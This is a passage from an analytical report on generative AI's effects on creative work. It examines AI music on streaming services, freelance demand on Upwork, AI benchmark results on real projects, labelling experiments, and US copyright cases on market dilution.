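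Like Graphite's comparison of web articles, comparing uploads with streams is unfair to AI music, because streams include decades of familiar music. New songs by unknown artists get few plays, whether or not they are made with AI.

Spotify offers better evidence, because it had no general ban on recommending AI music when Wu and colleagues examined it in the first half of 2026. They found that 93 per cent of AI music received few plays or none. By comparison, 88 per cent of all tracks on streaming services get fewer than 1,000 plays a year. The measures differ, but they suggest that the typical AI track does only somewhat worse than the typical track. Wu and colleagues also found that Spotify rarely recommended AI music, so even there the low play counts partly reflect its recommendations.

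Spotify has since become stricter. In September 2026 it began putting an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated and excluding them from recommendations by default. Spotify says the badge concerns who the artist is, not how the music was made, so a real person who releases AI songs under their own name does not get one. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reports that the company also stopped recommending over 50 million AI "slop" and spam tracks in a year. Low listening on Spotify will now be even weaker evidence of what people would choose.

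### AI songs in the charts

A few AI songs have found large audiences anyway. DW reported that a band called the Velvet Sundown reached a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025 before admitting to being a "synthetic music project". Sienna Rose, a suspected AI singer, released ten albums in four months that year and had three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart before anyone raised questions, according to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*.

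The clearest case is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by a project called MEOMURU, which reached first place on Melon, South Korea's most closely watched chart, on 13 November 2026 and stayed there for more than a week. Two professional songwriters wrote the lyrics, generated the melody, arrangement and vocals with Suno, and then reworked the melody and corrected the Korean pronunciation (Pyo, 2026, *AI music tops local chart*). The song had no established fans or television promotion, and spread through short videos on Instagram and YouTube, which a streaming service's filters do not control.

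"Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin is apparently the first AI-generated song to enter the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026). Flexin already had a following, and Stereogum's writer thought the song was terrible.

These hits show that a large audience will listen to AI vocals, but they are a handful out of tens of millions of uploads, and experienced musicians were behind at least two of them. They also suggest that singers could lose work. The Korean duo had spent a decade writing for human singers but used AI vocals for this song. A singer may have missed out on a recording session, although the duo might never have made the song if they had needed to hire a singer.

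### Telling AI songs from human ones

In November 2025, Deezer and the polling company Ipsos gave 9,000 people a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, and reported that 97 per cent could not tell the difference. This is odd, because guessing should do better than 3 per cent. Someone who flips a coin for each song gets all three right one time in eight, and someone who picks one song at random as the human one is right one time in three. Perhaps many people took the AI songs for human ones, or answered that they did not know. Deezer does not explain how it scored the answers, so the figure is a poor measure of people's ability.

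Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025 with songs that independent artists had released by 2019, before generators like Suno existed. Each participant heard four pairs, two matched at random and two in which the songs sounded alike, and said which song was AI-made. They could also answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". A fifth pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, was an attention check. The analysis covers 308 people.

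When participants named one song as the AI one, they were right 53 per cent of the time for random pairs, no better than guessing. They were right 66 per cent of the time for similar pairs, and 75 per cent for similar pairs with lyrics. A likely reason is that two songs in the same style leave fewer distractions, so an artificial voice stands out. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and people who already knew about AI music did better, while older people did worse.

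These percentages overstate how well listeners did, because they leave out the 43 per cent of answers in which participants did not pick one song. If those answers count as wrong, participants identified the AI song in about a third of cases. People probably detect AI songs less often in everyday listening than in the experiment, because Suno has improved since early 2025 and someone who hears one song in a playlist has nothing to compare it with.

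People may fail to identify a song as AI-generated without enjoying it. In an earlier study by Grötschla and others, described by Figueiredo and colleagues, participants generally preferred AI songs to independent artists' songs with the same descriptive tags. Independent artists are close to the right benchmark for a saturated field, because most musicians on streaming services are also little known. *Melody or Machine* (2025) reports that visitors to a public test site rated songs from several AI models as more realistic than human-made songs. Realism is a strange criterion for a song, however, and the ratings may mostly reflect polished production. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) also finds a preference for AI music, but it disappears when listeners learn that the music is AI-generated.

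Taken together, the tests give no reason to think that AI songs fail because they sound worse than the average upload.

### AI songs in people's playlists

In November 2026 Deezer and Ipsos published a second survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Among the 6,672 who stream music, 74 per cent thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer (2026) compared this with its records of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and transferred their playlists. Nearly 57 per cent of them had at least one fully AI-generated track in those playlists.

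The gap is evidence that people save AI songs without realising it, but it does not show that most of the 74 per cent were wrong. The two figures come from different groups of people. Those who switch services and transfer their playlists may be keener listeners with bigger collections, which are more likely to contain at least one AI track. If one saved song in 600 were AI-made, 57 per cent of people with 500 songs would have at least one. The 57 per cent is therefore compatible with AI's share of listening being below half a per cent.

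Attitudes to AI music are mostly hostile. In the survey, 69 per cent said fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, and 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out. Still, 61 per cent of users said they would try it out of curiosity, five points fewer than a year earlier. These answers may predict support for labelling AI music better than what people play, since many people who dislike it evidently cannot recognise it.

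### Musicians' income

The most widely quoted figure on musicians' losses is a forecast. CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, commissioned the study behind it with the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study estimated that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. That figure describes what might happen under the study's assumptions, not income that musicians have already lost. The study's sponsors also represent people who want payment and protection from AI companies, and Deezer took part in it.

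Spotify paid the music industry $11 billion in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024, according to *Spotify now controls 30% of global music revenue* (Wieduwilt, 2026). Even if AI songs had gone from nothing to 3 per cent of that money in a single year, everyone else would have received almost 7 per cent more than in 2024. AI uploads are therefore unlikely to have caused a large overall fall in streaming income so far. A typical musician may still not be better off, because labels and distributors take their share first and a few stars earn much of the rest.

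Studies of artists' earnings are of little help in measuring AI's effect on musicians. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* describes one that compares changes in earnings, employment and hours after late 2022 across artistic occupations with different levels of exposure to language models. That is a sensible way to look for effects on writers, but singers and drummers compete with music generators, which became widely available later and perform different tasks.

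Streaming figures also miss background music licensed for businesses and videos. Like the picture buyers who left Shutterstock, a café owner or video maker who generates a track instead of licensing one stops paying a composer, but this adds no streams. Composers of background music could therefore be losing work while AI's share of listening stays close to zero.

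## Freelance commissions and creative employment

Freelance platforms record the jobs clients post and the money freelancers earn. Their data therefore reflect the work lost when clients use AI to make a logo, a translation or a set of product descriptions instead of commissioning a person. Data from stock-image sites and streaming services don't capture this loss.

### Early losses on Upwork

On Upwork, one of the largest of these platforms, clients post short jobs and freelancers apply for them. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) collected the job histories of about 92,500 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, the writers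 and editors' monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. The two groups had followed parallel trends before then.

The 2 per cent figure is probably much too low. In a typical month 82 per cent of the freelancers started no job, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a similar function that is defined at zero. Its results can be read as percentages only when the counts are large. The researchers also estimated that the chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and that people who did find work got 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together these estimates imply that the number of jobs fell by roughly 14 per cent (1 − 0.90 × 0.953). The earnings estimate has the same weakness, and would have been different if the researchers had counted income in cents.

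Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, taking April 2022 as the starting point because OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 that month. These freelancers also lost jobs and income. A slump in demand for writing can't explain this similar loss, which began seven months earlier and affected a different group of people.

The data include only people with an active profile in April 2023, so they omit the losses of freelancers who had closed their accounts by then. They also exclude work that freelancers found elsewhere, which may have offset part of their losses.

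*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises a study in which Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts on a leading platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the kinds of writing and coding that are easiest to automate fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. Job posts measure client demand before freelancers react, but some never lead to a hire. The comparison would also exaggerate the loss if clients moved money from automatable to manual-intensive work, because posts would fall in one group and rise in the other.

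### Demand since the first year

Both studies describe the first months of tools that are now several generations old. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Ole Teutloff and others, which found that demand fell for work AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, and that it fell most for short jobs. This would make sense if clients try AI first on work they can check quickly, such as a 200-word product description, rather than on long projects that involve briefing, revisions and trust. In work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

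Translators had already lived through one round of this. Hui and colleagues cite research that Google Translate had reduced translators' employment before ChatGPT existed.

The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Both companies benefit if AI and freelancing seem compatible, but the report's figures for writers are bleak. The last column of the table gives each change as a percentage of the category's earlier share.

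| Category | Share of Upwork job posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year (percentage points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
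| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share of job posts in one year, long after ChatGPT's release, so the decline found in the early studies was not a brief shock. Chin and colleagues say that between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of all Upwork posts. Total posts were therefore falling too, so even a category that kept its share, as graphic design almost did, may have offered fewer jobs.

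Chin and colleagues also compared the Upwork posts with a sample of over 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5 per cent of the conversations and 1.3 per cent of the posts. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a pattern in which the work people mostly do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and the rest gained share. The comparison starts in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular, so it misses the initial drop.

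Some of the lost demand has returned as AI-related work. Posts that ask for AI skills or tools offer fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. These clients are therefore buying bigger projects rather than paying much more per hour. Many of these projects combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, and a copywriter who has lost clients may not have the skills to take them on.

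Company spending records show a similar pattern. Live in the Future's *For Every $1 Cut From Freelancers, Companies Spend $0.03 on AI* reports on a 2025 study by Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense-management software. Ramp's researchers followed thousands of firms from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Half of the businesses that used freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped altogether, and firms spent three cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers.

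The three-cent figure is a poor measure of what it costs to replace a freelancer, because a firm that cancels a marketing campaign also cuts its freelance budget without using AI to do the work. It is also unclear why half the businesses stopped using the platforms, since a business that bought one logo in 2022 may have had no reason to come back. Isolating AI's effect would require knowing how many of the platforms' 2018 customers had left by 2021. But if AI's cost advantage is anywhere near as large as the three-cent figure suggests, clients have a reason to switch even when the AI version is clearly worse.

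### Why the best-paid freelancers might lose most

Hui and colleagues also tested whether a strong record protects freelancers, and found no evidence that it does. Writers and editors whose past earnings were above the median lost an additional 1.2 per cent of jobs and 2.9 per cent of income, although the income figure could be due to chance. Among designers and artists, the additional losses were 7 and 14 per cent, and these are very unlikely to be due to chance.

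INFORMS's press release about the published version, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), makes the effect sound more dramatic. It quotes Hui as saying that every 1 per cent increase in past earnings brought a further 0.5 per cent drop in jobs and 1.7 per cent drop in monthly income. This can't be right as stated, because a freelancer who had earned 10 per cent more than a colleague would then lose about a further 17 per cent of monthly income, over three times the average loss for the whole group. The figures probably apply to a far larger difference in past earnings, such as one unit on a logarithmic scale, which would mean one freelancer had earned nearly three times as much as another.

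The usual explanation is that AI raises everyone to a similar standard, so clients stop paying extra for the best. Suppose a client values an article at 2 dollars for each point of quality on a 100-point scale. An expert scores 90 and charges 100 dollars, while a novice scores 60 and charges 50. The client gains 80 dollars by hiring the expert and 70 by hiring the novice, so the client hires the expert. With AI, the expert scores 92 and the novice 80. At the same prices, the gains become 84 and 110 dollars, so the client hires the novice, even though the expert's work has improved slightly. But if the client can generate an article that scores 70 for almost nothing, the gain is almost 140 dollars, and the client hires neither.

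In that example, levelling moves work from experts to novices and replacement takes it from both, so a fall in experts' jobs could come from either. Experiments support the premise of levelling, at least for office work. In the studies that Hasan cites, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent, and an AI assistant helped the least experienced customer-support agents most.

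Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested whether clients now choose freelancers differently. They followed 49,610 people who had worked on Upwork in 2022, through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict how many contracts a person would get, using four kinds of information: the person's self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the site, and price. They then measured how much each kind contributed to the prediction, and whether that changed more in occupations with a higher AI exposure score, which estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that would take at most half as long with a language model.

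After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed occupations, which are kinds of translation, fell by about 7 per cent relative to unexposed ones, and by 9.6 per cent in the final year. The contribution of the three kinds of information about skill and experience fell by 7.8 per cent, while that of price rose by 1.1 per cent. UCLA Anderson Review explains to general readers that a competitive rate matters more than a stellar portfolio.

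The measurement does not fully support that reading. The model has no separate variable for occupation, but profile text reveals it, since people mostly describe themselves in the language of their trade. When clients simply want fewer translators, the model associates translation-heavy profiles with fewer contracts and attributes the drop in demand to education, reputation and self-description. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows mechanically from the fall in demand, but stress that the contribution of price rose regardless.

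Two further tests bear more directly on levelling between experts and novices, and both results are consistent with it. In exposed occupations, people with strong credentials and reputations lost more of their usual advantage in winning contracts, and work shifted further towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang saw profiles and hourly rates only as they stood in March 2026, so their data omit people who had closed their accounts and treat anyone who cut their rate after losing clients as having always charged the lower rate. They argue that rates change little over time.

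Top earners lost more than others in the early study partly because freelancers who rarely get work have few jobs to lose. If AI took a tenth of everyone's work, a freelancer with two jobs a month would lose one every five months, while a freelancer with one job every ten months would lose one about every eight years. Both would have lost the same proportion of their work, but on the scale Hui and colleagues used, the busier freelancer's loss would look about ten times as large.

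Freelancers disagree about who loses most to AI. Hasan interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025, of whom 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of those 16 thought the losses fell elsewhere. Five named beginners or people who don't update their skills, three named basic tasks and three named other fields. One freelancer said local designers had an unwritten rule never to make a logo for less than five dollars, but that some now made them for one to three dollars. That person blamed inexperienced competitors and template sites as well as AI. Another said that clients offered less, saying they could do the job with AI, a claim that can lower a freelancer's pay even if the client is wrong or never uses AI.

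Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how such a loss can happen but not how often it does. They also suggest that beginners may be losing jobs while experienced people accept lower prices. Levelling probably explains part of the shift towards cheaper freelancers. The evidence that the best freelancers lose most is good for designers in the first year after image generators appeared, but much weaker for writers.

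### Whole projects done by AI

The levelling of freelancers hardly matters if clients can give AI the whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests how often they can. It uses 240 past projects bought from experienced Upwork freelancers, including animations, logos, audio production, floor plans and product designs. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars.

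An AI system receives the brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version. The AI passes if most of them think its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators know which version is the human one, so prejudice against AI could affect their judgments.

| AI system | Share of projects passed | Number out of 240 |
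|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Manus was the best system when the test came out in October 2025. The last three scores came later, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The best score rose more than sixfold in under a year. Because the test has only 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 20 per cent.

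Part of the improvement comes from larger budgets and automated feedback. Early systems could spend at most 30 dollars on a project. In the newer tests the limit was 50 dollars, or 150 for Fable 5, and a second AI program criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. A system that spends close to 150 dollars on a job a person would do for 200 has a small cost advantage, far less than for a stock picture or a short article.

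In 2025 AI's successful projects were mostly creative work, especially making sound effects, logos, advertisements and written reports, and separating vocals from music. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, compared with an average of $633 for all projects, so AI managed the cheaper jobs first. The failures were often crude. Evaluators saw videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, childlike drawings made of basic shapes, and a house that looked different from one view to the next.

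The newest systems make less obvious mistakes. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were too rough for a professional piece. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model delivered with it was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge in place of people, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. This is a reason to discount any test in which AI grades creative work made with AI.

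AI systems were no worse at projects that take people a long time than at shorter ones. AI can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained person does quickly. A commission's price and length are therefore poor guides to whether AI threatens it.

The pass mark is strict for a saturated field. A café owner may be content with a free AI logo that is a little worse than a designer's, in which case the AI has replaced a freelancer even though it would fail the test. The index also covers little of the short writing work that has disappeared fastest from Upwork. On the other hand, it leaves out jobs that require talking with the client, where a person may have the advantage.

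OpenAI's GDPval test gives AI single tasks from many professions instead of whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as close to human parity on the kinds of task it covers, such as writing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the tasks in both tests are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job. But a freelance commission is often a task of this kind. An agency may need a copywriter only to write one press release, for example. This helps to explain why short writing jobs disappeared while AI still fails at most whole design projects.

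Tests show that the latest models still struggle to meet the standards of demanding clients. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though few buyers of product descriptions are as demanding.

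Many clients may prefer a freelancer who uses AI to one who doesn't, or to AI alone. In Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, 66 per cent of the site's clients reported high trust in freelancers' work done with AI tools, and 26 per cent trusted work by AI alone. However, Upwork earns money from freelancers' contracts, and its survey probably missed people who had stopped hiring freelancers.

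### Artists' jobs and pay in official statistics

Most writers, designers and musicians don't find their work on Upwork. To see what has happened to artists in general, Makridis used employers' payroll data, which measure salaried jobs well, and household surveys, which also include self-employed people.

In most estimates, earnings held up about as well after late 2022 in occupations more exposed to language models as in less exposed ones, and in some they did slightly better. Some estimates show weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations, but others do not. Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Makridis suggests that artists may be spending more time trying out and revising ideas without being able to charge more. For example, if someone who earns 4,000 dollars a month goes from 160 hours of work to 170, monthly pay stays the same but hourly pay falls by about 6 per cent.

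In a separate survey, frequent AI users reported both more satisfaction and more burnout, but much of the link to AI use disappeared when Makridis compared the same people's answers at different times.

The comparison misses the effects of AI on illustrators and photographers, as it does for musicians, because Makridis, like Siddiq and Zhang, used an exposure score that covers only language models. Siddiq and Zhang's version scores legal translation at 0.80 out of 1 and photography at 0.02, although sales of human-made pictures on the stock site fell after AI images arrived. If photographers and illustrators count as unexposed, their losses to image generators lower the comparison group's results, and writers look better off than they are. The study is therefore better evidence about writers than about illustrators, and even for writers it would miss a loss that affected all artists equally.

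The results also do not cover the newest tools. Makridis describes the results as short-run findings from the early period after ChatGPT's release, and expects hiring and contracts to change before pay does.

### What creators report

Surveys of creators, such as British novelists and Japanese artists, show more harm than the statistics do. The respondents are not a random sample of their profession, because unions and associations usually survey their own members, and members who have lost work have the strongest reason to reply.

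Suppose an illustrators' association has 10,000 members and 1,500 of them, or 15 per cent, have lost commissions to AI. If a fifth of those 1,500 answer its survey but only a twentieth of the other members do, the association receives 300 replies from illustrators who have lost commissions and 425 from those who have not. It would report that 41 per cent of illustrators have lost commissions to AI.

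Surveys and interviews can also miss losses. Illustrators who have moved to other jobs have probably left the association and so don't receive its questionnaire. Hasan recruited only people with an active profile, so his interviews miss freelancers who had already quit. Creators who still have work cannot know about jobs that clients never offered them. Surveys are more useful for learning which kinds of work people have lost and how clients justify lower offers than for estimating how many people have lost income.

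### Why both can be true

Steep losses on platforms can occur while national earnings stay flat, mainly because platforms account for a small part of creative work. Suppose a country has 100,000 writers, of whom 92,000 earn an average of 53,000 dollars a year from salaries, books and regular clients, and 8,000 earn an average of 10,000 dollars from short online commissions. If AI reduced the online income by 30 per cent, the average for all writers would fall by about 0.5 per cent, from 49,560 to 49,320 dollars.

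| | Before | After, if nobody leaves | After, if 3,000 online writers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of writers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 97,000 |
| Total income | $4,956 million | $4,932 million | $4,932 million |
| Average income | $49,560 | $49,320 | $50,845 |

Average earnings fall by half a per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in a survey of artists. If 3,000 of the online writers give up, the average rises by 2.6 per cent, because the people who left were the lowest paid. A statistician who looked only at average earnings would conclude that writers were prospering. Employment figures would show the departures only if those people had been counted as writers. Household surveys usually record a person's main job, so a teacher who wrote product descriptions in the evenings would not be counted as a writer.

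AI can also affect freelancers sooner than employees. A client can stop posting jobs the day after trying ChatGPT. A newspaper or design studio has contracts, notice periods and staff who do much more than write short texts, so it is more likely to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries. A staff writer may gain from AI while the freelancer who used to help out loses the work, and payroll data cover only the staff writer.

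Platform figures can also exaggerate losses for creative workers as a whole, because they compare one kind of freelance work with another, and some freelancers who lost writing jobs have moved to other kinds of work. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which the more exposed freelancers bid for higher-value contracts outside their old field, though their existing knowledge limited how far they could move.

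The losses on platforms may show up in national statistics later, as fewer people start creative careers. Hasan points out that beginners learn on the small, basic jobs that are disappearing. A designer who would have spent two years making cheap logos before joining a studio may now find no way into the profession, and earnings surveys will not count people who never enter it.

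## Labels, copyright and payment for training data

How much work creators lose to AI depends partly on rules that companies and governments can change. Amazon doesn't tell customers which books contain AI text, for example, and US courts have not settled whether AI companies need permission to train on human work.

### Labels and readers' judgement

Labels can help human creators only if people treat a work differently once they know that AI made it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions in 30 of the styles, such as Cockney and science fiction. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw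 correct ones, and some saw the labels swapped.

| Labels | People choosing the AI text | AI models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

When the texts were correctly labeled, the share of people's choices going to the AI text fell by 7.5 percentage points, enough to remove its small lead. The headline figure for people's bias, 13.7 points, is larger because it compares correct labels with false ones. A shop that labels AI books truthfully would see only the smaller effect. Even 7.5 points may overstate the effect for ordinary authors, because the label on the human text named Queneau, a well-known writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, using only AI models as judges, and found the same bias.

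Labels affected the AI models' choices far more than people's. The models chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23 per cent of the time when it was labelled as GPT-4's and 90 per cent when it was labelled as Queneau's. They praised the phonetic spelling in the human version when the labels were correct, but called the same text incomprehensible or a caricature when the labels were swapped. If a company has an AI model rank creative work and shows it the labels, honest labels may therefore hurt AI work more than they would if customers chose for themselves, and falsely labelling AI work as human may help it more.

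In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans confirmed across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

Labelling human work seems to have less effect than labelling AI work. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that an AI label lowered how much people valued short online content, while a "human-made" label did not clearly raise it, probably because people assume that a person made a work unless told otherwise. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tend to credit the art they love to human artists. Human creators therefore gain little from labelling their own work and depend on AI users to label AI-generated work.

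### What people pay

In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work. Two experiments with real money found no sign of such a premium.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 Americans read the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had written it, while the other half believed that Brown had. The readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average offer, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups. Over a third said they would pay more for human writing, but even their offers did not clearly depend on the label.

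This experiment rules out a large effect on payment but not a small one. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so the drop in ratings would lower offers by only about 1.3 cents. A sample of 654 people is too small to detect that reliably. The researchers also asked for money halfway through the story, when many readers probably wanted to know how it ended. People scrolling through thousands of titles decide much earlier, when a label may matter more. In the field test of advertisements, for example, an AI label cut clicks by almost a third.

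Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, created a small market for computer games. Participants improved a plain game, such as a version of Pong, by sending three messages to an AI coding agent. They earned whatever another participant was willing to pay to play their game instead of the plain one. An AI model designed other games by sending the same agent a single message, without human help. Players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI-designed games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators drew offers that were closer to those for the AI's games but still lower. Both the amateurs and the professionals had expected to beat the AI.

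Telling players who had designed each game made little difference. Across the studies, players offered 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them. They did not favour human designers more when they knew those designers would receive their money. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 cents either way on the effect of labels, so a label could still be worth a few cents to a human designer. Even with labels, though, players clearly offered more for AI-designed games. An AI agent wrote the code for all the games, so the experiment tested whether people pay more for human ideas, not what they would pay for something a person made by hand. Conlon and Schwardmann are also unsure whether the result applies to markets dominated by stars, such as music and books.

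Steam, a large online shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that about a fifth of new games in 2025 carried the notice. It also reports that games with the notice had earned an estimated 660 million dollars in total, so it has evidently not kept all buyers away. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of these games than in those of comparable games. But reviewers have already bought the game, so their complaints do not show how many people saw the notice and decided not to buy.

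### Readers who suspect AI

Without labels, readers have to guess whether a book is AI-generated. In early 2026, the researcher Victor Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers for *Is This Book AI-Generated?* A language model classified 38 of them, or 4.4 per cent, as expressing suspicion of AI authorship. The share was 35 per cent for books about generative AI and below 6 per cent in each of the seven other categories, which included gardening and American history.

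Some reviewers who called books AI-generated had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used the term as an insult for dull writing. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT, so those accusations cannot have been right.

Self-published authors attract more suspicion. Dibia's figures imply that 8 of 15 self-published books drew at least one accusation, compared with 11 of 52 from established publishers. Self-published books may contain more AI text, but an honest self-published author has no publisher to vouch for them and no easy way to disprove the accusation.

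The accusations had no visible effect on sales. The accused books had a median rank of 5.5 on Amazon's bestseller lists and the others had a median of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that accusations don't hurt sales, because a book whose sales had collapsed would have dropped off the lists.

### Known names and everyone else

A preference for human work helps creators most when buyers already know them. A reader who wants the next novel by a favourite author will not accept an AI book instead, while someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball has little reason to care who made it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between producers and buyers might create a preference for human work where labels did not, but a typical seller on a stock-image site never meets the buyer.

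Even famous artists are not fully protected, because other people can profit from their reputations. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that putting an artist's name in the request for an AI picture made people like the picture more and pay more for products that carried the picture. Columbia Business School suggests that human artists may be able to keep their prices up by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's, but there is little sign yet that this works on a large scale. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI art, as an early sign of a separate market for human work, but finds no evidence there of a lasting price premium.

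The typical creator would probably gain more from rules about which works a platform shows people than from labels, copyright or payment for training data. Deezer, for instance, keeps AI songs out of its recommendations whether or not listeners care who made them.

### Copyright and market dilution

US copyright law allows people to copy a protected work without permission if the use is fair. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market.

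A novel written with a chatbot usually doesn't reproduce anyone's text, but authors can still argue that training on their books harms the market for those books by letting people produce huge numbers of competing ones. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. The legal term is broader than the economic one because it covers any sales that human works lose to large numbers of AI works.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, supported this argument in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It warned that the speed and scale of AI output could seriously dilute markets for works like those in the training data. For example, it said that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of human-written ones. The office acknowledged that the argument was untested, and courts do not have to follow its view.

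Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, took up the argument a month later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that market dilution would often defeat a fair-use defence. The authors lost because they had barely raised the point and had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama's output was reducing, or would reduce, sales of their books. Chhabria suggested that AI might hardly affect famous authors but could stop the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to keep writing.

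Two days earlier William Alsup, a judge on the same court, had rejected the dilution argument in a case against Anthropic. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works.

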